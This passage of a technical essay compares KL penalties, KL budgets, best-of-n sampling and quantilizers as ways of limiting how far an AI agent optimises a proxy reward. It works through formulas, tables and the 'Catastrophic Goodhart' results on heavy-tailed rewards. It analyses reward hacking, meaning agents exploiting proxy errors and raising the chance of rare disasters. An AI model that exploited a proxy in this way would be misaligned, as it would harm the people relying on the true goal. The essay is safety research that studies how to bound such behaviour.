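The same formula is used in robust optimisation, where an adversary shifts a distribution within a KL limit to maximise the expected loss. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the dual for that problem. Jin and colleagues apply it to training, with an adversary that has a budget of 0.01 nats and puts more weight on the segments of text where the model's loss is highest. Finding the worst case takes a search over only one number, however many segments there are.

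### One coefficient for each budget

It remains to show that two different coefficients cannot use the same budget. Let s = 1/β and ψ(s) = ln E_p0[exp(sU)], which is ln Z. The first derivative of ψ is the expected reward under the tilted policy, and the second is the variance of the reward under that policy. Averaging the logarithm of the density ratio gives

KL(P_β‖p0) = s ψ′(s) − ψ(s)

Differentiating with respect to s leaves s ψ″(s), or Var(U)/β, because the two ψ′ terms cancel. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the result in this form. Since s changes by −1/β² for each unit of β, the slope in terms of β is

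d KL/dβ = −Var(U)/β³

with the variance taken under the tilted policy. The variance is positive unless every action that the base distribution takes has the same reward, so KL falls steadily as β rises. A similar calculation gives −Var(U)/β² for the slope of the expected reward. Dividing that by the slope of KL gives β, which confirms the shadow price by another route.

| β | Probabilities for rewards 0, 1, 2 | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
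|---|---|---|---|
| No departure allowed | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.03, 0.14, 0.84 | 1.81 | 3.67 |
| Approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 4.61 |

Any budget between 0 and 4.61 nats therefore has one matching β. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that varying the strength of the tilt traces out the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

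The conversion depends on the task, as it did for η. Suppose the best action were ten times rarer, with base probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. The same β of 0.5 would then produce a divergence of 0.47 nats instead of 0.92. Rescaling the rewards also changes the conversion. A designer who copies β from one project to another may therefore get a much larger divergence in the second.

One case has a simple formula. If the proxy reward follows a normal distribution under p0 with standard deviation σ, tilting raises its mean by σ²/β and uses σ²/(2β²) nats. Setting the divergence equal to B gives

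β = σ/√(2B)

so halving β quadruples the budget. The gain in expected reward is σ√(2B). This may bear on something that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained by their account, a 2022 finding that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL during training. Tilted policies would produce that pattern if rewards were close to normal, although a model partway through training need not be close to any tilted policy.

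*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) extends the correspondence to methods that only come close to the optimum. If a policy stays within the KL budget and earns at most ε less than the best reward possible under that budget, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most ε/β. In the example, any policy that stays within the budget of 0.92 nats and earns at least 0.78 is within 0.1 nats of the tilted policy. This strengthens the case for a common scale, because the result covers any method that earns close to the most reward its KL budget allows, whether or not the method has β as a setting.

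### Budgets that the agent does not use up

The three-action agent gains nothing from a budget above 4.61 nats, because at 4.61 nats it already takes the best action every time. A budget of 5 nats would leave 0.39 unused. Another nat would add no reward, so the shadow price is zero. The dual gives the same answer. With B = 5, its upper limit falls towards 2, the highest reward available, as β approaches 0.

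A KL budget stops binding at ln(1/m) nats, where m is the total base probability of the highest-scoring actions. This threshold can be small. If an automatic checker marks answers as right or wrong and the base model is right 20% of the time, a budget of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats is enough for the agent to be right every time. A budget of 3 nats would then not restrain the agent, even though many larger budgets do bind in other settings.

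A slack budget, which corresponds to β = 0, can also leave the policy undetermined. When several actions tie for the highest reward, the agent can divide its probability among them in any way that stays within the budget, including always giving the same answer if the budget is large enough. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a KL penalty picks out a single optimum where reward alone allows many. As a positive β approaches 0, that optimum approaches the base distribution restricted to the highest-scoring actions, which keeps the variety of the base model's correct answers.

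### Penalties that people use as budgets

Practitioners often set a penalty coefficient, β, while thinking about a limit on KL divergence. Lambert introduces β as the strength of a constraint and describes much of the research on this kind of training as a study of how to use a "KL budget". According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. They raise β when the divergence is too high and lower it when the divergence is too low, which amounts to searching for the β that matches a chosen budget B.

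The robotics paper *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (2020) uses the dual directly, fixing a KL limit and learning the matching coefficient by gradient steps. The coefficient starts at the average standard deviation of the estimated values of the available actions. If those values were normally distributed, this coefficient would correspond to a KL budget of half a nat, so it is a sensible starting point.

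The plainest statement of the one-scale view is in an online forum post, which calls a KL penalty against a pretrained model "basically a more mathematically-elegant version of quantilization". According to the post, both methods start from a distribution known to be reasonably safe and optimise it by a bounded amount. It adds that the field arrived at this approach by accident, since developers mostly wanted to keep the text from becoming incoherent.

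The derivations support much of this, since each method maximizes proxy reward within a limit on divergence from p0, and each limit has a matching penalty. The tilted policy is also smoother because it has no cutoff and no ties to break. But the 1/q bound on hidden harm comes from a fixed cap on the density ratio, which a KL penalty does not set.

The comparison also assumes that the base distribution stays the same, and the forum post warns that it may not. Developers can train in several stages and measure each stage's divergence from the one before. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty. It adds that regularisation is returning as models use more tools, but now limits drift from the distribution that generated the training samples rather than from a fixed reference model.

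When a policy is tilted in stages, its total KL from the base distribution can be much larger than the sum of the KLs for each stage. Yang and colleagues show that tilting twice towards the same reward is equivalent to one stronger tilt whose 1/β is the sum of the two 1/β values, so two stages at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one at β = 0.25. In the three-action example, the first stage moves the policy 0.92 nats from the base, and the second moves it 0.80 nats from where the first ended. These add up to 1.72 nats, but the final policy is 3.67 nats from the original base distribution and takes the rarest action 84% of the time.

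## Converting between quantile size, best-of-n and KL

Quantilizers and best-of-n can both be placed on the KL scale. Each has a short formula for KL divergence if the proxy reward is continuous, meaning that two draws from the base distribution never get the same score.

### Formulas for continuous rewards

A quantilizer gives every action that it takes the same density ratio, 1/q, so the average logarithm of the ratio is simply

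KL = ln(1/q)

Under the base distribution, the ratio is 1/q for a fraction q of the actions and 0 for the rest, so its average square is q × 1/q² = 1/q. Subtracting the square of its average, which is 1, gives

chi-squared = 1/q − 1

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9. Its max-divergence and its Rényi divergence of order 2, ln(1 + 9), are also 2.30 nats. The Rényi divergences of all orders are equal because the ratio has only one nonzero value.

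One way to build a quantilizer is to keep drawing outputs until one reaches a fixed score. Beirami and colleagues call this method rewind-and-repeat and derive the same KL formula for it. If a fraction q of outputs reach the score, the method takes 1/q draws on average. They also show how to estimate its KL without knowing q. If the first success comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the KL on average.

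For best-of-n, let F(a) be the base probability that a random draw scores no higher than action a. This is the action's percentile rank, and under the base distribution it is uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that all n draws have a rank of at most u is uⁿ, and the derivative of uⁿ gives the density ratio:

ratio = n × F(a)^(n−1)

The ratio rises from 0 for the worst action to n for the best, so the max-divergence is ln n. The average of ln F over the actions that best-of-n returns is −1/n, so averaging the logarithm of the ratio gives

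KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The average square of the ratio under the base distribution is n²/(2n − 1), and subtracting 1 gives

chi-squared = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives these formulas along with those for several other divergences.

For best-of-n the orders do not agree, so the matching q depends on which divergence the designer wants to match:

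| n | KL (nats) | q with the same KL | q with the same chi-squared | q with the same largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.0027 | 0.0020 | 0.001 |

For large n, the three values of q are close to 2.72/n, 2/n and 1/n. Best-of-100 therefore has the same average departure from the base distribution as a 2.7% quantilizer, but the same maximum departure as a 1% quantilizer.

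The chi-squared column also helps gauge the effective share of a candidate pool after selection. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses 1/(1 + chi-squared) for this. The share is exactly q for a quantilizer and 23% for best-of-8.

### When the same output can come up twice

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula for best-of-n, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper limit when outputs are discrete, as text is. Their example amounts to a fair coin, with heads worth 1 and tails worth 0. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n tosses come up tails, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since heads can at most double in probability, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. With 10 tosses the true KL divergence is 0.685 nats, but the formula gives 1.403 nats, and its value keeps growing with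 n.

To see why, we can picture the percentile ranks as a line from 0 to 1, on which each output occupies a stretch as long as its base probability. More draws push the winning rank towards 1, and the formula counts all of that movement, including movement within a single stretch, which does not change the output. Mroueh's proof uses the same idea in the form of the data processing inequality, by which merging outcomes can never increase a divergence. The quantilizer's formula can overstate the KL in the same way. With q = 0.3 it gives 1.20 nats for the coin, but the quantilizer always returns heads, so the actual KL is 0.69 nats.

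The error is small when repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two draws from the base distribution match. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error for best-of-10 is below 0.0002 nats. Once n is much larger than 1 divided by the probability of the best output, the error grows without limit. This problem is typical of short factual answers. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 draws from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

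Their corrected estimator uses ε, the base probability of the output that best-of-n returned. Write s = (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance that n new draws would all miss that output. The estimate is

s × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/ε)

When ε is tiny, s is close to 1 and the estimate reduces to the old formula. For 10 tosses of the coin, the estimate gives 0.687 nats, close to the true 0.685. Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate is an upper limit on the KL when ε is the probability of the highest-scoring output. They conjecture that it is still an upper limit on average when ε is the probability of the returned output, which is the only output a developer sees in practice. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials support the conjecture.

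Published curves that use the uncorrected formula, including those of Gao and colleagues, overstate the KL of best-of-n whenever outputs repeat. The real trade-off between reward and KL for best-of-n is therefore at least as good as it appears in those curves.

### Best-of-n as a tilt on ranks

Best-of-n has an exact place among the tilted policies. Its density ratio for continuous rewards can be rewritten as

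n × F(a)^(n−1) = n × exp((n − 1) × ln F(a))

A tilted policy has the ratio exp(U/β)/Z. The two match if the reward is ln F instead of U, with

β = 1/(n − 1)

and Z = 1/n. Best-of-2 is therefore the best policy for the reward ln F at β = 1, and best-of-101 is the best policy at β = 0.01. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive this bridge and add a correction term to the reward for outputs that can repeat. They use it to train a model that imitates best-of-n with a single draw.

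The logarithm penalizes low ranks heavily. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises ln F by 3.9, but moving from the median to the very top raises it by only 0.69. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid poor outputs than to find exceptional ones. The size of the scores also doesn't matter, since any change to U that preserves their order leaves ln F the same. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two features make the rank reward more robust to reward hacking. That is plausible when a proxy exaggerates how good some outputs are, but the rank reward doesn't help when the proxy ranks a bad output highest, as in the text generator with the rare bad output.

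Win rate is the chance of outscoring a random draw from the base distribution, so it depends only on how outputs rank. With continuous rewards, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), and a q-quantilizer has a win rate of 1 − q/2. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that draw and score outputs, but suboptimal for expected reward.

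Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for a single draw from a continuous distribution, tilting on ranks and tilting on scores give the same policy exactly when the proxy reward is the logarithm of the rank, up to a shift and a change of scale. Such a reward has a maximum, and lower scores become exponentially rarer. With other rewards, including normally distributed ones, the two policies can be close but not identical. With d equally likely outputs and a log-rank reward, they differ by about 0.16/d² nats for n = 10.

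Running best-of-n on the results of best-of-n is the same as running best-of-n² once. Adding up the KL of each round therefore understates the total, as it does with tilting in stages. Ten rounds of best-of-2, at 0.19 nats each, are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which is 5.93 nats from the original base distribution.

### How much reward each method gains for the same KL

Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed under p0 with standard deviation σ. The table gives each method's gain in average proxy reward at the same KL divergence.

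| KL (nats) | Tilting | Best-of-n | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.62σ (β = 1.61σ) | 0.56σ (n = 2) | 0.31σ (q = 0.82) |
| 1.40 | 1.67σ (β = 0.60σ) | 1.54σ (n = 10) | 1.28σ (q = 0.25) |
| 3.62 | 2.69σ (β = 0.37σ) | 2.51σ (n = 100) | 2.31σ (q = 0.027) |
| 4.61 | 3.03σ (β = 0.33σ) | 2.85σ (n = 271) | 2.67σ (q = 0.01) |
| 5.91 | 3.44σ (β = 0.29σ) | 3.24σ (n = 1,000) | 3.08σ (q = 0.0027) |

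Tilting necessarily comes first. The differences are modest except in the top row, and a designer with roughly normal rewards could use the table to convert between all four settings.

The order changes if the methods are held to the same cap on the density ratio. With a cap of 100, a quantilizer gains 2.67σ and best-of-100 gains 2.51σ. No tilted policy stays under any cap here, because the ratio keeps rising with the score and a normal distribution has no highest score. Quantilizers also do better for a given amount of computation, as Beirami and colleagues point out. A 1% quantilizer built by rewind-and-repeat takes 100 draws on average, the same number as best-of-100, and gains more.

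The tilting column follows the earlier formula, σ√(2 × KL). Mroueh proves that no policy, however it is trained, can gain more than this at a given KL if the reward's tails under p0 are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. A larger gain from the same KL therefore requires a reward with heavier tails.

With only a few possible actions, the choice of divergence can matter more than the choice of method. In the three-action example, tilting with β = 0.5 has a KL of 0.92 nats and earns 0.83. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 has a max-divergence of ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats but a KL of only 0.09 nats, and it earns 0.28. Its KL is so low because the cutoff falls within the common worthless action, which the quantilizer still takes 75% of the time. Lowering q to 0.15 raises the quantilizer's KL to 0.92 nats and its reward to 0.73, much closer to the reward from tilting at the same KL. Best-of-10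 earns 0.75 with a KL of 0.90 nats.

These figures describe ideal policies, and trained models can fall short of them. Choi and colleagues trained a language model by direct preference optimisation and measured its quality with a separate reward model. Its quality improved about half as much as it would have under ideal tilting at the same KL divergence. A developer who measures a trained model's KL can look up the matching β, but the model's gain may be smaller than the figure for that β.

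### Softening the choice among n draws

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature to best-of-n that plays the same role as β. The agent draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(U/β). As β approaches 0, this becomes plain best-of-n. As β becomes very large, every draw has an equal chance of being picked, so the agent samples from the base distribution. If β stays fixed while n grows, the result approaches the tilted policy.

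It does so because the two methods differ only in what they divide by. A tilted policy divides exp(U/β) by Z, its average over the whole base distribution, while soft best-of-n divides by the average over its own n draws. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most

sinh²(1/(2β))/n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With β = 0.5 and 100 draws, the limit is 0.014 nats. With β = 0.1, the same limit would take about 400,000 draws. The dependence on 1/n cannot be improved in general, so strong tilting requires very many draws.

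Even so, the extra setting can help. In an example with three outputs, plain best-of-n stayed below the best possible trade-off between reward and KL until n was about 50, whereas soft best-of-n came close to it with fewer draws. The random version of best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also comes close, with a single setting, μ. It makes one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of further draws with mean μ. If the proxy reward is uniform, its KL exceeds that of the tilted policy with the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats.

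*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n with an imperfect proxy and finds that softening reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor. At a fixed n, softening also keeps the agent closer to the base distribution, so some of this benefit may come from optimising less.

### What happens as texts get longer

The best-known result linking best-of-n to KL budgets concerns very long texts. Yang and colleagues consider a text of m tokens, each drawn independently from the same distribution, whose reward is the sum of the tokens' rewards. They allow a KL budget of δ nats per token, or mδ in total, and set n = exp(mδ), which keeps best-of-n within that budget. As m grows, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy approaches 0.

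The proof starts from the fact that high average rewards become exponentially rare as texts get longer. A random text of m tokens averages a reward of at least s per token with probability about exp(−m × J(s)), where J(s) is the rate. The best of exp(mδ) draws will average roughly the s for which J(s) = δ, because higher averages are too rare to turn up. The tilted policy with the same KL budget also averages this s. Two policies that stay within the same KL budget and earn almost the same reward must be close to each other, because the earlier result bounds their divergence by ε/β.

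In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to text with memory, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is the sum of scores for short stretches of text. The result therefore no longer requires tokens to be independent, which was its least realistic assumption. The same reasoning covers a quantilizer with q = exp(−mδ), because its cutoff approaches the same average reward while its KL stays within mδ. In this limit, q, n, B and β lie on one scale.

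The limit only concerns divergence per token, though, so the total divergence between the two policies could keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the length of the text. The policies also differ in structure at any finite length. In an example from Yang and colleagues with two tokens and two draws, best-of-n returns the best pair 7.8% of the time. If its tokens were independent, as they are under the tilted policy, it would return that pair 11.2% of the time.

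The required number of draws is also impractical. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws, and one of 500 tokens needs about 5 × 10²¹. Using 100 draws for a 500-token answer allows less than 0.01 nats per token. If n stays fixed while texts get longer, both policies eventually have almost no divergence per token from the base distribution, so they can be expected to agree per token.

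Mroueh's bound for finite n contains a factor that grows exponentially as β falls. For a uniform reward between −1 and 1 and n = 100, the bound exceeds e²⁷⁰ nats, which is too loose to be useful. Yang and colleagues' numerical tests, which used randomly generated distributions and rewards, are more informative. With more than 1,000 outputs, best-of-n was always within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, the gap stayed below 0.5 nats, which is large compared with many of the budgets in the tables above.

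### Counting in bits

According to an argument from an online forum, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ᵏ scores as well as a perfect optimiser whose strategy must fit into k bits, give or take a constant number of bits. This gives a similar scale, based on how long a description of a strategy has to be.

In one direction, suppose the best strategy that fits into k bits has a base probability of at least 2^−(k+c), for some constant c. Then the top 2^−(k+c) of the base distribution contains only strategies that score at least as well as that one, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−(k+c) does at least as well as the optimiser.

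In the other direction, a short program called a pseudo-random generator can produce a fixed list of strategies that look like random draws from the base distribution. About one in every 2ᵏ entries is in the top 2⁻ᵏ, so one of these should appear within a small multiple of 2ᵏ entries. Its position in the list takes about k bits to write down. The optimiser can specify this strategy by giving the generator and the position, so it does at least as well as the quantilizer.

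This second construction is essentially best-of-n with n = 2ᵏ and a fixed random seed. Identifying the winner among n draws takes log₂ n bits, which equals the max-divergence of best-of-n. For 100 draws, this is 6.64 bits, or 4.61 nats.

Both directions of the argument depend on assumptions about the base distribution. The first assumes that it favours strategies with short descriptions, which may not be true of human behaviour. The second assumes that a short program can sample from it. A program that imitates people would be long, though its length would not count if the optimiser were already given it. The constants also matter, because ten extra bits would turn a 1% quantilizer into a 0.001% one, so the comparison is only informative when k is much larger than the constant.

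A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ᵏ draws a strategy afresh each time and never makes any strategy more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. An optimiser that always chooses the same strategy can far exceed that ratio. The forum author compared only proxy rewards, which don't reflect this difference. The author's conclusion that quantilizers fail therefore doesn't follow from researchers' earlier judgment that limits on an AI's output are unsatisfactory.

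## Why equal KL does not mean equal protection against rare disasters

The conversions above match policies by KL divergence, but the bound on hidden harm depends on the largest density ratio, which can differ enormously between policies with the same KL. This is the main argument that the settings can be put on a common scale but don't provide the same guarantee. The difference matters most for disasters that ordinary behaviour almost never causes.

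### A one-in-a-million disaster

Suppose ordinary behaviour causes some disaster with probability 1 in a million. By Taylor's bound, a 1% quantilizer causes it with probability at most 1 in 10,000. If the proxy reward is continuous, the quantilizer's KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.61 nats.

To find the worst that any policy with 4.61 nats can do, sort the actions into those that cause the disaster and those that don't. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so a policy that causes the disaster with probability x has a KL of at least

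x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

The policy has exactly this KL if it leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. Setting the formula equal to 4.61 gives x ≈ 0.38, so a policy with the same KL as the quantilizer can cause the disaster 38% of the time, about 3,800 times the quantilizer's limit.

The density ratio for the disaster is then about 381,000, and its logarithm is 12.85. KL weights this logarithm by the disaster's new probability, so the disaster contributes 0.381 × 12.85 = 4.90 nats. The other actions reduce the total by 0.30 nats, to 4.60.

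Making the disaster rarer helps surprisingly little:

| Base probability of the disaster | Limit for a 1% quantilizer | Limit at the same KL (4.61 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 25% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 18% |

The formula implies that x is at most (B + ln 2)/ln(1/p) for a KL budget of B. This limit depends on the base probability p only through its logarithm, so the limit for a disaster that is a million times rarer is about half as high.

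To match the quantilizer's limit of 1 in 10,000, a KL budget would have to be 0.00036 nats. With a normally distributed proxy reward, that budget allows a gain of 0.027 standard deviations, about a hundredth of the quantilizer's gain. Best-of-271 limits the risk even though its KL is 4.61 nats, the same as the quantilizer's. It can't make any action more than 271 times as likely, so it causes the disaster at most about 1 time in 3,700.

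### When the proxy favours the disaster

The 38% figure is a worst case, and an agent reaches it only if the proxy reward favors the disaster. Suppose the proxy gives the disaster a reward of r and everything else 0. Tilting multiplies the disaster's odds by exp(r/β), a case of a formula that *GARDO* (2025) gives for diffusion models. At β = 0.075r, this factor is about 617,000, which raises the disaster's probability to 38% and gives a KL of 4.61 nats. Since tilting earns the most proxy reward for its KL, an agent with a budget of 4.61 nats would choose this policy.

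That example is slightly unfair as a comparison, because nearly all the actions tie and a 1% quantilizer would use almost none of its nominal 4.61 nats. Suppose instead that ordinary actions have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the disaster has some fixed score. A 1% quantilizer now has a KL of 4.61 nats and causes the disaster 1 time in 10,000 whenever the disaster scores above the cutoff of 2.33. A tilted policy with the same KL does the following:

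| Score of the disaster | Matching β | Probability under tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.009% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 33% |

When the proxy overrates the disaster only moderately, tilting is about as safe as quantilizing. It becomes less safe when the disaster scores far above anything ordinary. The last row also has the largest β, which would normally suggest the most cautious agent. But this agent uses most of its KL budget on the disaster, and the larger coefficient only keeps the total within 4.61 nats.

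### Heavy-tailed rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, studies the extreme case of this. Its results concern heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax). Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are not.

Their first theorem states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as anyone likes and a KL as close to zero as anyone likes. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. It scales all the actions above the threshold by one factor and all those below it by another. The agent now gets a reward of more than t about c/t of the time, so its average rises by roughly c or more. If F(t) is the base probability of exceeding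 t, the KL is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/F(t))

For a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Its average is 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives:

| Threshold t | Base probability above t | New probability above t | KL (nats) | Gain in average proxy reward |
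|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 15 |

The gain stays the same while the KL falls almost to zero. If the new probability shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t, the gain grows without limit and the KL still goes to zero. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), the same change at t = 1,000 gains about 10 but uses 9.9 nats of KL, and raising t doesn't reduce the KL required.

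This also breaks the correspondence between budgets and penalties. The earlier derivation required Z, the average of exp(U/β), to be finite, but Z is infinite at every β when the reward is heavy-tailed and has no upper limit. The agent then has no best policy under any penalty coefficient, and it can reach arbitrarily high average proxy reward under any KL budget above zero. A cap on the density ratio still limits that average. In the example above, a 1% quantilizer averages 6.96, the most any policy under the same cap can achieve.

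Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, which choose one token at a time. This works because each token only adds to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a model can reproduce any reweighting of whole texts by adjusting its next-token probabilities.

The proxy can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true utility, which the designers actually care about, and X is the error. If V has light tails and X has heavy ones, the near-zero-KL policies above have enormous proxy reward but no more true utility than the base distribution. The paper's title calls this outcome "catastrophic", which is a strong word because the agent loses the benefit of optimising but does no worse than the base distribution.

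However, the construction works for any heavy-tailed quantity, including a hidden cost. If ordinary trading has heavy-tailed losses, some policy with almost no KL divergence from it has an arbitrarily large expected loss, whereas a 1% quantilizer's expected loss is at most 100 times that of ordinary trading. As before, whether an agent would find the high-loss policy depends on whether the proxy favours it.

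### What light tails guarantee

If the tails are light, a KL limit does bound the average reward, and the possible gain goes to zero as the KL does. For a KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true utility of the tilted policy grows without limit as β approaches 0.

When Z is finite at every β, tilting shifts V exactly as it would if the proxy had no error, because independence lets exp(U/β) split into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). The error only uses up part of the KL. If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, then 4.61 nats give a true gain of 2.15, compared with 3.03 under a perfect proxy.

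Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the proxy makes large errors only on outputs of middling quality and scores all the others correctly, an agent that selects for very high scores gets middling outputs that the proxy overrates, however high it sets the threshold. Gao and colleagues observed true quality falling under optimisation, which independent light-tailed errors can't produce. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility were dependent in those experiments, perhaps because outputs that exploit the proxy also tend to be bad.

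### Quantilizers can also stop gaining

Heavy-tailed errors are a problem for quantilizers too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* includes a theorem about an agent that samples from the base distribution conditional on U exceeding a threshold. This agent is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error X is independent of the true utility V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the agent's average true utility returns to that of the base distribution as q shrinks.

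Suppose V is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and X exceeds x with probability 1/x³:

| Threshold on U | q | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 |

A very high total almost always comes from an extreme error, because a V large enough to account for much of it is even less likely. By the last row, the agent learns almost nothing about V by selecting for U.

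So a cap on the density ratio doesn't make a bad proxy useful, but it still limits hidden cost without any assumption about tails or independence. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes later work on the same kind of selection, in which the relative thickness of the two tails determines whether more optimisation remains useful, becomes useless or does harm. In the worst cases, the expected value of the true goal falls without limit as q shrinks. A designer who wants protection from a quantilizer therefore has to choose q and keep it fixed.

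### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. To see how the rewards were distributed, they scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a base model.

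Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2.2, and Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats from Llama, which is very large for a gain of less than 0.03 in average reward.

More recent data support this. Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model score 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. All four score distributions had negative skewness, between −0.75 and −0.22, so their longer tails were on the low-scoring side, which is harmless.

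This evidence suggests that the extreme form of the problem is unlikely for ordinary chat models, but it isn't conclusive. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues also point out that many real-world quantities, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed, so future rewards based on them could be as well. The 38% calculation doesn't require a heavy tail, only one rare disaster with a high enough score.

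### Bounding the reward restores a cap

The best reply on behalf of KL penalties is that designers can bound the reward. If U always lies between 0 and R, then exp(U/β) is at most exp(R/β) and its average, Z, is at least 1. The tilted policy's density ratio therefore satisfies

exp(U/β)/Z ≤ exp(R/β)

Setting the right-hand side to 100 gives β = R/ln 100, or 0.217R. An agent with that coefficient can't make any action more than 100 times as likely as the base distribution does, so it has the same bound on hidden cost as a 1% quantilizer. It causes the one-in-a-million disaster at most 1 time in 10,000, even if the disaster gets the maximum proxy reward. Z is also at least exp(m/β), where m is the base distribution's average proxy reward, and this tightens the bound to exp((R − m)/β). If m is R/2, then β = 0.109R is enough to keep the limit at 100.

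I think this reply succeeds, but the guarantee lowers the average reward. For a proxy reward that is uniform on [0, 1], β = 0.217 gives an average reward of 0.79 with a KL of 0.58 nats, while a 1% quantilizer averages 0.995. The cap also rises very quickly as β falls. At β = 0.05R it is about 485 million, which is too high to protect against a one-in-a-million disaster.

A KL budget can still allow a likely disaster when the proxy is bounded. In the earlier example, the proxy gave the disaster a reward of r and everything else 0, and a budget of 4.61 nats led to a 38% chance of disaster because the matching β was only 0.075r. Developers who adjust β during training to hit a KL target lose the guarantee unless they also keep β above a fixed floor.

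Aminian and colleagues use a different bound that does apply to budgets. If a reward lies between 0 and R, its average can rise by at most R × √(KL/2). The same bound applies to a hidden cost with a limited range, but at 4.61 nats it is 1.52 times the largest possible cost, so it doesn't exclude any possible increase. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent over-optimisation even when rewards are bounded, and propose a chi-squared penalty instead.

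Bounding a reward can also make it a worse description of what the designers want. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped profits, which would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

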